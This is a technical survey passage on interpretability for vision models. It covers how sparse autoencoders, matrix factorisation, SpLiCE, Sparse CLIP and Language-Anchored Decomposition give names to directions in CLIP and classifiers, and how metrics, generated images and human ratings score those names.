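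Recovering the directions requires an extra assumption, because (0.7, 0.7) could mean 1 part snow or 0.7 parts dog plus 0.7 parts car. A method that minimizes the total number of parts chooses snow, since 1 is less than 1.4. This works if most pictures show only a few of the concepts. A dog beside a car produces (1, 1), which the same method would misread as 1.4 parts snow.

The choice of directions also matters. Bau and colleagues found that random mixtures of AlexNet's channels are harder to name than the channels themselves.

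### Sparse autoencoders and matrix factorisation

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the activations of many unlabelled images. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained one on CLIP's image embeddings. For an embedding a, the encoder W_E and the decoder W_D compute

z = ReLU(W_Eᵀ a)

â = W_Dᵀ z = z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + … + zₕpₕ.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and the decoder vector pⱼ is the direction that latent j adds to the reconstruction â. There are many more latents than neurons. Training minimises

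‖â − a‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second, the sum of the latents' activations, keeps most of them at zero.

Newer versions often set a fixed limit instead of a penalty. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, use

z = BatchTopK(W_Eᵀ(a − b)), â = W_Dᵀ z + b,

where b is a learned offset. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest latent activations in a batch of n inputs and sets the rest to zero. They chose k = 30 and 32 times as many latents as the layer has neurons.

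Non-negative matrix factorisation is an older way to find directions. It stacks the activation vectors of many images as the rows of a matrix A and looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries,

A ≈ U Wᵀ.

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) write both factorisation and sparse autoencoders as minimising ‖A − UWᵀ‖² under different constraints. Each column of W is a direction, and the matching column of U gives its strength in every image. Factorisation requires U and W to be non-negative. A sparse autoencoder uses an encoder to compute U from A, with at most K active latents per input. Researchers usually factorise one class at a time into a few dozen directions, whereas an autoencoder learns thousands from a whole dataset.

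Neither method guarantees directions that a person would recognise. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) cites two problems that earlier researchers found with sparse autoencoders. Training on similar data can produce an entirely different set of latents, so the names from one run may not apply to the next. A latent can also fail to activate on a clear example of its concept because a narrower latent activates instead. A "bird" latent might stay inactive on owls if there is a separate latent for owls.

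Even a clean latent can have an ambiguous name. Ro and colleagues note that a latent labelled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of fur. To distinguish the two, they crop a photograph twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and compare where the latent is active in the area the crops share. Activations stay in place for latents that depend on local detail but tend to move for those that draw on the wider image.

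### Comparing a direction with a list of words

A latent trained on CLIP's image embeddings can get a name without any probe images. If only latent j is active, the autoencoder's output points along pⱼ. This output is in the space where CLIP places images near their captions, so Rao and colleagues look for the word whose embedding is closest to it:

name of latent j = the word v for which cos(pⱼ, T(v)) is largest.

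T is CLIP's text encoder, and the vocabulary is CLIP-Dissect's list of 20,000 common words. Some latents got names that are hard to reduce to an object. For example, the latent named "asleep" activated on sleeping animals of different species.

Rao and colleagues asked people to judge latents whose decoder vectors were close to, moderately close to or far from their assigned words. The closer the match, the more the latent's top images had in common, so a low cosine similarity is a useful warning sign. The latents were also more consistent and better named than CLIP's own neurons, which were named with CLIP-Dissect. Because both the unit and the naming method differed, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

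The vocabulary still limits which names a latent can get. Two latents were both named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added those two phrases to the vocabulary, each latent got the right one. When they instead removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge, respectively. Someone who saw only those names could easily conclude that CLIP had latents for European capitals.

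Narrow concepts cause a different problem in autoencoders that learn broad concepts first and then add detail. The decoder vector of a "leatherback turtle" latent may contain mainly what distinguishes it from other turtles, and that difference need not be close to any word. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, therefore add back the broader latents:

name of latent j = the word v for which cos(pⱼ + Σ pᵢ + b, T(v)) is largest,

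where the sum covers the parents of latent j. Latent i is a parent if it is active on a large enough share of the image patches where j is active. People's own one- or two-word descriptions were closer to the resulting names than to names drawn at random, which is a low bar, and Wittenmayer and colleagues acknowledge that the naming could be better.

In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) rotate CLIP's space so that a few coordinates account for most of each embedding, then name each new axis with its nearest word. The rotation adds no latents, preserves distances and can be undone exactly. In their user study, people preferred the resulting concepts to those of a sparse autoencoder. A coordinate can be strongly negative, but a word such as "lure" describes only the positive end of its axis.

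### SpLiCE starts from the words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, work in the opposite direction. Instead of learning directions and looking for words, they use the words as the directions. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes this as the difference between a fixed and a learned dictionary. SpLiCE's dictionary contains the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of a large image collection, after removing near-duplicates. For an image embedding z, SpLiCE finds the weights w that minimise

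‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with no negative weights,

where each column of C is the embedding of one word or phrase. Most weights come out as zero, leaving roughly 5 to 20 terms per image. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. They also subtract the average image embedding from z and the average word embedding from C, since CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its space.

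SpLiCE describes images, so there are no latents to name. Averaging its descriptions over a class can reveal what CLIP associates with that class. For the monarch butterflies in ImageNet, one of the strongest terms was "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation photographs of monarchs show purple flowers.

The weighted words preserve most of CLIP's accuracy when it classifies images by their similarity to class names. But embeddings reconstructed from these words are often no closer to the originals than embeddings reconstructed from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think the lost information is mostly non-semantic. Some of the loss must come from gaps in the vocabulary, though, because adding ImageNet's class names, such as "red-breasted merganser", clearly improved the results on ImageNet.

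### Training CLIP to have features with names

Sparse autoencoders trained on both image and text embeddings from CLIP don't necessarily find concepts that the two share. Qin and colleagues report an earlier finding that most of these autoencoders' latents activate only for images or only for texts. Instead of training an autoencoder, they trained CLIP itself with a ReLU after the final layer and 72 times as many outputs, for a total of 55,296. The resulting model, Sparse CLIP, uses fewer than 1% of its features for a typical input. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 77%, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP model trained as a baseline.

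Most features respond to both images and texts, so naming one only requires passing words through the text encoder and seeing which activate it most. Qin and colleagues used 98,619 words, made up of the first word of every WordNet entry and 20,000 common words. One feature responds to British banknotes, buildings and food, but its top words are mostly city names. Another responds to both dog roses and rose hips.

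The evidence for the names is mainly examples like these, though Qin and colleagues say that top words and images agreed for most features. Names can also go out of date during training. One feature's top words changed from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" and then to "David Beckham". The biggest limitation is that the names apply only to the newly trained model and can't be transferred to a CLIP model already in use.

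### Reading names from the weights

Gentile and colleagues name directions in an existing CLIP model without showing it any images. They analyse attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between image patches. Each head has a matrix W_VO that determines what it moves. A singular value decomposition splits it into

W_VO = U Σ Vᵀ.

Each column of U is a direction the head reads, the matching column of V is the direction it writes in response, and the matching entry of Σ is the strength of the link. Gentile and colleagues project the writing directions into CLIP's shared space and compare them with terms from ConceptNet.

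A single nearest term would often be incomplete. If the list contains "red" and "apple" but not "red apple", a single term can describe only the colour or the fruit in a direction for red apples. The method therefore builds a short list of terms for each direction. At each step, it adds the term that best matches the part of the direction not yet explained, with a bonus for similarity to the terms already chosen. In the last layer examined, the strongest direction of one head got "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". A direction in an earlier layer got "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos", which together suggest pairs better than any one of them does.

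Gentile and colleagues tested whether the names were useful by having a language model use them to pick out directions related to backgrounds. They switched those directions off, and CLIP then classified birds on land and water backgrounds. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, while switching off the same number of random directions reduced it to 45.1%.

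Working from weights avoids bias from the choice of probe images, but the weights show only what a head can write, not how often it does so, which depends on the images. Singular value decomposition also forces a head's directions to be at right angles to each other, though the concepts may not be. Even 50 terms did not reconstruct every direction fully.

### Directions in models that don't share CLIP's space

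The nearest-word shortcut compares a direction with CLIP's word embeddings. For an ordinary classifier, this comparison is meaningless. The two vectors often have different numbers of entries, and even when the numbers match, the entries don't correspond. Reordering a layer's neurons, and the next layer's weights to match, would leave the classifier's outputs the same but change the direction's cosine similarities to the word embeddings.

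One solution is to name the latent like any other unit, from the images that activate it, using CLIP-Dissect or a multimodal language model. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) use a language model even for CLIP's own latents. The model describes the features in each top image that help to identify the image's category, and a language model then summarises the descriptions into candidate names. Gong and colleagues discard the candidates to which a language model gives low scores.

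Under the instructions, a name should score highly only if it describes something visible, is useful for the task and does not refer to a shortcut such as the background. This filter makes sense for building a classifier with sensible concepts but is bad for auditing one, because it removes the names of the spurious cues that an auditor is looking for.

### Language-Anchored Decomposition

In July 2026, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, introduced a way to connect CLIP's words to directions in an ordinary classifier without retraining it. Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD) uses the same equation as matrix factorisation but takes one of the two matrices from CLIP. It handles each class separately:

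1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, proposes short visual concepts for the class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. Filters remove near-duplicates and phrases that give away the class name, leaving r = 25 concepts.
2. For each image, draw a small red circle at one position of a grid, usually 7 × 7, and compute the CLIP score of the marked image for every concept. Repeat this for all positions. The scores form a matrix S with one row per position in each image and one column per concept.
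3. Pass the original images through the classifier and record its last activation maps as a matrix A, with the same rows as S and one column per channel.
4. Keep S fixed and find the matrix W that minimises

½‖A − S Wᵀ‖², with W ≥ 0.

With 100 images and the 512 channels of ResNet34, A is 4,900 × 512, S is 4,900 × 25, and W is 512 × 25. Column k of W is a direction in the classifier's activation space, named after the concept that produced column k of S.

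Explaining a new image requires no CLIP scores. LAD now keeps W fixed and finds the strengths Ŝ that minimise

½‖Ŝ Wᵀ − A‖², with Ŝ ≥ 0.

Column k of Ŝ gives a heat map for concept k. Its share of the reconstruction is

ĉₖ = ‖Ŝₖ‖ ‖Wₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖Ŝⱼ‖ ‖Wⱼ‖,

where Ŝₖ and Wₖ are the k-th columns. This share doesn't measure how much the concept affects the prediction, so Akash and colleagues test that separately. Insertion measures how well the prediction recovers as they add the most important concepts, and deletion measures how far it deteriorates as they remove them. Higher is better for both.

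The tests compared LAD with ICE, CRAFT and FACE, which factorise activations into directions without naming them. FACE also adjusts its directions to preserve the classifier's predictions. The tests used a ResNet34 on 500 ImageNet classes and a ResNet50 on 364 Places365 scenes. "Same class" is the fraction of images for which the classifier keeps its original prediction when given the reconstructed activations.

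| Method | ImageNet: same class | ImageNet: insertion | ImageNet: deletion | Places365: same class | Places365: insertion | Places365: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.994 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.947 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.995 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

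LAD has the best insertion scores, and FACE has the best deletion scores. Akash and colleagues attribute FACE's lead to the fact that it can use any direction that matters to the prediction, including ones that have no name. The deletion ranking varies with the network. LAD was slightly ahead for one larger ImageNet model (0.953 against 0.951) and well behind for another (0.867 against 0.961).

To test whether the language matters, Akash and colleagues learned S as well as W from the same ImageNet activations. The classifier still predicted the original class from the reconstructions every time, and insertion fell only from 0.973 to 0.942, but deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that the words guide the factorisation towards directions the classifier uses.

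This is good evidence that CLIP's maps improve the directions, but weaker evidence that the words help, because the comparison removes the language and the fixed maps at the same time. Fixed maps for another class's concepts would be a useful control. The scores also don't test the names, since swapping the labels "pointy ears" and "whiskers" after the fit would leave every number in the table unchanged.

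The heat maps check the names more directly, and they don't always support them. For electric guitars, "maple neck" consistently marked the neck, while FACE's leading direction moved between parts. For skin lesions, most concepts marked the border and surrounding skin instead of the interior, which dermatologists usually consider more important. In a vision transformer, the heat map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head. Deletion there was only 0.02, though Akash and colleagues point out that the transformer predicts from a separate token that the deletion leaves intact.

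Fitting W takes 0.03 seconds per class, compared with 0.5 for CRAFT and 2.6 for FACE. The first run is slower overall because the CLIP maps take about 6 seconds and the list of concepts takes another 15.

### Is it discovery if the names come first?

LAD, which Akash and colleagues call a method of concept discovery, is closer to testing 25 guesses about each class. The list of concepts is complete before the fit begins. The fit gives little weight to concepts that don't match the classifier's activations, but it can't add new ones.

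A language model produces the guesses from the class name. For "carton", it would probably suggest cardboard edges and printed labels. Bykov and colleagues found that one of the units with the most influence on that class responds to Chinese text, which the language model would be unlikely to suggest. Rao and colleagues make a related objection to concept bottleneck models, which classify images from named concepts. They argue that if people choose the concepts in advance, the network may not be able to detect them.

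A sparse autoencoder can keep a direction that no word fits. The direction may get the wrong name, as with "prague", but the images that activate its latent most strongly can reveal the mistake. LAD uses only named directions, so it splits such a direction between the remainder, A − ŜWᵀ, and whichever named directions resemble it. A shortcut can therefore appear in the explanation under the name of something harmless.

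The perfect "same class" scores don't rule this out. LAD fits W only to images of one class, so even a crude reconstruction is likely to look like that class, and ten concepts were enough to score 1.000. Longer lists do improve the deletion score, which rose from 0.902 with 25 concepts to 0.953 with 50. But the average reconstruction error did not improve (1.483 with 25 concepts, 1.543 with 50), so the extra names did not account for more of the activations.

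Anyone using LAD should therefore examine the remainder as well as the named concepts. The last step of a ResNet averages the activations over all positions and takes a weighted sum to score each class, so each score is exactly the sum of a part from the named directions, a part from the remainder and a constant. If the remainder contributes much, users can factorise it without names and look at the images where each new direction is strongest, which may show which concept is missing from the list.

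## Scoring how well a name fits

A name for a neuron, a sparse autoencoder latent or a direction from LAD can be too general or too specific. If a unit activates only on dogs, "animal" is too general. Most pictures of animals don't activate the unit, so the name has a low response rate (the fraction of images showing the concept that activate the unit). If a unit activates on all cats, "black cat" is too specific. Many of the activating images show no black cat, so the name has a low concept share.

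In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most wrong names are either too specific or too general. A name that covers only one meaning of a polysemantic unit is too specific. "Bird" is too general for a unit that activates only on flying birds. A name is also too general if it describes something that appears in all the top images but often appears in other images without activating the unit.

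### The "pet" unit

In the earlier example of six animals, the unit activates on two dogs and a cat but not on the other three. This example shows why a score must account for both failures. The last column applies IoU, Network Dissection's overlap score, to whole images.

| Name | Concept share | Response rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
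| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" tie on concept share, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" tie on response rate. Neither measure alone can therefore single out "pet", which is the only name with a perfect IoU.

Papers usually call these two quantities precision and recall, but they disagree about which is which. If you treat the unit as a detector for the concept, the concept share is its precision and the response rate is its recall. The terms are reversed if you treat the name as a prediction of when the unit will activate, as Oikarinen and colleagues do. Their "recall" is therefore what Zhou and colleagues called "precision" in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2015). The safest way to tell which quantity a paper means is to check the denominator, which is the number of activating images for the concept share and the number of images with the concept for the response rate.

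### What goes into a score

Every score of this kind compares the unit's activation vector a with the name's concept vector c, as naming does, but with the name already fixed. Oikarinen and colleagues fit the evaluations from 19 earlier studies into this framework, which they call NeuronEval. The evaluations differ in their metric, source of concept labels, granularity (one entry per image or per pixel, for example) and images. Network Dissection computes IoU per pixel, using human outlines as labels and images from Broden. INVERT computes AUROC over whole images from ImageNet, using the dataset's own labels.

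Separating these choices lets researchers change one at a time. It also makes some mistakes easier to spot, such as scoring a name on the same images used to produce it, which inflates the scores of names that fit those images by chance.

Some metrics need both vectors rounded to 0 or 1. If A is the set of images that activate the unit and C is the set that show the concept, the F1 score is

F1 = 2|A ∩ C| / (|A| + |C|).

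It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always put names in the same order. Correlation can use the activations without rounding:

correlation = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (n σₐ σ_c),

where ā and c̄ are the averages of the two vectors, σₐ and σ_c are their standard deviations, and n is the number of images.

The framework doesn't cover evaluations, such as MILAN's, that compare a name with a person's description of the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues consider such comparisons unreliable because a polysemantic unit, or one that responds to a particular graphic pattern, may have no single correct description. The framework also leaves out a unit's effect on the network's output.

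### Tests with missing and extra labels

A good metric should give a correct name a higher score than a version that is too specific or too general. To test this, Oikarinen and colleagues started with the concept vector of the best name for each unit and damaged it in two ways:

- Missing labels: remove each positive label with a probability of one half, as if the name covered only half of the concept.
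- Extra labels: add positive labels to random images until there are about twice as many, as if the name covered much more than the concept.

They rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1, then checked whether the damage lowered the score by more than 0.001. They used real units from vision and language models in eight settings, and simulated units whose activations matched a concept exactly. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of units in every test. The table gives the results for real units.

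| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Concept share | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Response rate | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
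| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off changes. Only the first five of the 18 metrics passed. WPMI, the score used by CLIP-Dissect, was borderline because its result depended on its settings.

AUROC in the table means the same as it does for INVERT, although Oikarinen and colleagues call it "inverse AUC". Their plain "AUC" measures whether activating images have higher concept scores than other images. It fails in the opposite direction, with 95.0% for missing labels and 59.2% for extra labels.

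### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show a concept and the unit activates on exactly those 10. The correct name then gets a perfect score on every metric. If five of the 10 images lose their label, the concept share and the IoU fall from 1 to 0.5 and the correlation falls to 0.71. But the accuracy is still 0.9995, because the unit's activations match the labels on 9,995 images. The AUROC is 0.99975, because the five images that are still labelled activate the unit more than almost all the others.

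The same damage is easy to see when a concept appears in about half of the images, because removing half of its labels then lowers the AUROC by 0.17. A metric can therefore look reliable on a balanced test set but be almost useless for a sparse autoencoder latent that activates once in 10,000 images. Concept Induction's coverage has the same weakness because it is the accuracy on a selected set of images.

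Changing the sample of images does not easily solve this problem. Researchers who study language models often score a name on a mix of the most activating inputs and random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random inputs. This mix makes the concept look far more common than it is, and even correlation then fails the test with extra labels. The sample can still be useful if the calculation corrects for the oversampling.

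Random labels are artificial mistakes, so the researchers repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier with narrower and broader classes from WordNet. The same five metrics passed. The researchers call the results essentially identical, which is true of those five metrics but less so of some others. Accuracy, for example, fell for 46% of units with random extra labels and for 71% with a real broader class.

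Passing is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but it depends on the unit's average activation, which doesn't matter to the network's function because the next layer can cancel it out. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the concept units in a bird classifier, cosine similarity became almost useless for picking out the correct names. The change didn't affect correlation, because correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting the averages.

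### Units whose function is known

A more direct test uses units with a known correct name, such as the output units of a classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every unit against every candidate name and used AUPRC to measure how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.

Correlation had the highest average score at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity (0.867), AUPRC (0.841), and F1 and IoU (0.814 each). The response rate, which had failed the label tests, was close behind at 0.804. AUROC scored 0.757, the difference in average activation 0.695, and the concept share 0.672. Using top and random inputs lowered correlation's score to 0.661, below all the other measures listed here.

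Metrics that use the full range of activations generally did better than those that round them to 0 or 1. Rounding discards information, and a single cut-off rarely suits every unit in a layer. The main uncertainty is whether the ranking also holds for hidden units, which may behave differently from output units. Correlation is still a good choice for the main score, and reporting the concept share and the response rate beside it shows how a name fails.

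### CoSy: testing a name on generated pictures

Most methods for scoring open-ended names face a practical problem, because no dataset has labels for every phrase that a language model might write. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, avoid the need for labels by generating pictures of the name:

1. Give the name to an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, in a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the concept. Generate 50 pictures.
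2. Run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and record the unit's average activation on each.
3. Compare the two groups using AUROC and the mean activation difference (MAD).

The second score is

MAD = (average on generated pictures − average on control images) / standard deviation on control images.

A MAD of 0 means that the two groups activate the unit equally on average.

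Kopf and colleagues first checked the method on 50 output units in each of four ImageNet classifiers. The correct names averaged an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random names. Generated pictures activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same class did, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. Prompts for close-ups produced the pictures most like ImageNet's photographs of objects, while the simpler "photo of" worked better for scenes.

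They then compared three naming methods on 50 hidden units from each of six networks. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Network | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
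| ResNet50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has an advantage here because it chooses names by AUROC. By MAD, CLIP-Dissect was ahead on five of the six networks. MILAN often scored close to chance, partly because it wrote names such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can't easily draw. Kopf and colleagues reply that a name should be understandable anyway, but people do understand "white areas", so a low score for such a name may reflect the generator's failure.

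The same problem affects their finding that names fit early layers worse than late ones, since early layers respond mainly to colours and textures. FALCON also scored near 0.5 in that comparison, but the researchers had switched off the filters it normally uses to skip units it can't explain.

### The objection to generated pictures

CoSy labels the generated pictures as showing the concept and all the control images as not showing it. If the name is "dog" and the control set is ImageNet, thousands of the control images do show dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this is a real case of the missing-labels test. AUROC and MAD suit such incomplete labels because missing labels hardly change their scores. For the same reason, they give a correct name and one that is too specific almost the same score.

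A name that is too narrow can still score well. If a unit responds to all cats but is named "black cat", pictures generated from that name would strongly activate it. The name would get an excellent score, and the test wouldn't show that white cats activate the unit just as much. The check with random names doesn't address this, because a random name is usually unrelated to the unit rather than slightly too narrow.

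The objection also applies to the pictures Dalal and colleagues found on Google and to those Ferrando and colleagues generated from their descriptions. Both tests are good at exposing a name that has nothing to do with the unit, such as "paper_towels, jar", but they are much weaker evidence that the name covers everything the unit responds to.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring the response rate on generated pictures, measuring the concept share by having people rate real activating images, and combining the two into an F1 score. Another option is to have a model label every image for the concept, including the control images, instead of assuming the prompt supplies all the labels.

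### Why ratings of top images mislead

The usual human study has the opposite bias. Participants see a unit's most activating images and judge whether the name fits them, which measures only the concept share. A name that fits every top image gets a perfect score even if the unit stays inactive on thousands of other images that show the concept. For example, the name "animal" would score highly for the pet unit.

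A unit's top images may also be unrepresentative of its other activations. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2025) found that activations below the maximum help uncover complex relationships a model has learned.

Researchers rely on top images largely because they are cheap to label. Calculating a correlation requires labels for whether the concept is present in images from the whole probe set. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that labelling all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600 for one name and one unit. A small random sample would often contain no images of the concept.

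Rater errors are another problem. The online workers in the study were wrong about 23% of the time. If a concept appears in one of 1,000 images, a single worker with this error rate would mark about 230 of them as containing it.

### Choosing which images to rate

The images that matter most for the correlation are those with the largest values of |(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄)|, such as images that both activate the unit strongly and show a rare concept. The ideal sample would choose each image with a probability proportional to this value. But cᵢ is exactly what the raters are supposed to find out, so Oikarinen and colleagues use an estimate from SigLIP, the model that also supplies the scores for Linear Explanations. The probability of choosing image i is

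q(i) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(i) + 0.2 / n,

where the second term gives every image some chance of selection. To correct for the uneven sampling, the calculation weights each rated image by (1/n) / q(i). An image with 50 times the usual chance of selection therefore counts for one fiftieth as much. This separates the method from the mixture of top and random inputs that failed the label tests.

The sampling cuts the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13, but the benefit depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. With 180 images per unit, the average error of the estimated correlation fell from 68% to 9% for the concepts SigLIP recognised best, but hardly changed for those it recognised barely better than chance.

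### Combining the raters' answers

Suppose two of three workers say that an image shows a harvestman. A majority vote would count the concept as present. But harvestmen are rare, and workers are often wrong, so the two may well be mistaken. *Beyond Top Activations* uses Bayes' rule instead. If y of m raters say yes, the probability that the concept is present is

π(1 − η)^y η^(m−y) / [π(1 − η)^y η^(m−y) + (1 − π)η^y (1 − η)^(m−y)],

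where η is the error rate and π is the probability before anyone rates the image.

With an error rate of η = 0.23 and a prior of π = 0.05, two yes answers out of three give only a 15% probability that the true answer is yes, and three out of three give 66%. If SigLIP's estimate raises π to 0.5, two out of three give 77%. The researchers report results with π fixed at 0.05 for all images and with SigLIP's estimate for each image.

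A test of the procedure used ten units of a ResNet-50, with 600 images per unit, nine raters per image and ImageNet's labels as the correct answers. Together, the sampling and the Bayesian calculation cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a factor of about 40. The main study used 180 images per unit and three raters per image, at $0.004 per rating, so each name cost $2.16 to score.

### Which naming methods fit best

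The study scored names from the five methods compared earlier, on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). Its correlations replace the earlier averages, which came from the 2025 draft of *Beyond Top Activations*. That draft used half as many images and only two raters per image.

| Method | ResNet-50, with SigLIP's estimates | ViT, with SigLIP's estimates | ResNet-50, raters only | ViT, raters only |
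|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.126 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| INVERT, one concept | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.056 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.069 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. But scoring with the raters' answers alone removes any advantage from SigLIP's corrections, and its lead over CLIP-Dissect was then not statistically significant on either network (p = 0.06 for the ResNet and 0.43 for the ViT). The order of the remaining methods varied by column.

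A separate test offers some support for the ranking. For each class in three other datasets, the researchers found the ResNet unit whose name was closest in meaning to the class and measured how well that unit detected it. Units found through Linear Explanations did best on all three datasets, though on Places365 their AUROC was 0.727 and CLIP-Dissect's was 0.726. Describe-and-Dissect did worst on two of the three.

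The methods that use language models gained little from their extra running time. Naming every unit in the ResNet layer takes about five minutes with CLIP-Dissect, 55 hours with Describe-and-Dissect and 255 hours with MAIA. MAIA sometimes produced the best description, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but at other times it returned "Undetermined Selectivity". Both language-model methods might do better on sparse autoencoder latents, whose top images are more likely to represent everything they respond to.

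The averages are low partly because a correlation of 1 would require a unit to have the same activation on every image with the concept, while real units respond more strongly to some examples than to others. Many of the ResNet's units are also polysemantic, such as one that activates on both trains and invertebrates. The transformer has several units with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to activate only on ibexes and mountain goats.

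Allowing more than one concept in a name can improve its score, but doesn't always. In an automated evaluation where SigLIP supplied all the labels, Linear Explanations' score rose from 0.241 to 0.377 on the ResNet and from 0.297 to 0.349 on the transformer when it could combine several concepts. With three-concept formulas, INVERT's score rose from 0.187 to 0.234 on the ResNet but fell from 0.134 to 0.110 on the transformer.

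### When human raters are worth the cost

SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 100 human ratings per name combined with SigLIP's estimates, or about 800 human ratings without them. With fewer than about 100 ratings per name, SigLIP alone is therefore the better choice. Between 100 and 1,000, combining the two works best, and above 1,000 the human ratings are more accurate on their own. These figures come from ImageNet classes, which SigLIP recognises well. For satellite images or X-rays, human ratings may be worth paying for at much smaller numbers.

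The reliability of human ratings depends on who gives them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the online workers in the main study was only 0.19 for the transformer's names and 0.27 for the ResNet's. When three of the researchers rated images for the ten units in the check, their agreement was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for the workers. Workers who can't recognise a medical finding or a species of beetle will also tend to score simple names above accurate technical ones, so names from a specialist vocabulary need raters who know the field.

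## Comparing the three sources of names on the same network

Naming methods usually differ in their images, vocabulary and matching rule at once, so a difference in their scores rarely shows which source of names is better. Two studies kept at least some of these the same. Oikarinen and Weng compared CLIP with hand labels on the output units of a scene classifier. Dalal and colleagues compared Concept Induction, CLIP-Dissect and the language model GPT-4 on the layer that contains the "cross_walk" neuron.

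### CLIP and hand labels on output units

Oikarinen and Weng used a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and tested the 267 output units whose class name is also a Broden label. Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect used the same Broden images and concept list, but only Network Dissection used the human labels.

CLIP-Dissect named 155 of the 267 units correctly (58.05%) and Network Dissection 117 (43.82%). The two methods also use different matching rules, and Network Dissection's overlap score suits output units badly, so the gap doesn't show that CLIP recognises scenes better than the people who labelled them. With hand labels, a near miss counts as a complete miss, while CLIP gives it a middling score. This difference matters because Broden has few images per scene.

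Hand labels do much better with a rule made for whole images, as INVERT's results on ImageNet classifiers showed.

The vocabulary matters at least as much as the source of the labels. Oikarinen and Weng ran CLIP-Dissect with five vocabularies on the same ImageNet classifier and probe images. They scored each name by how close it was in meaning to the class name, with an identical name scoring 1.

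| Vocabulary | Average closeness to the class name |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.420 |
| 3,000 common words | 0.416 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.470 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.526 |
| The 1,000 class names | 0.975 |

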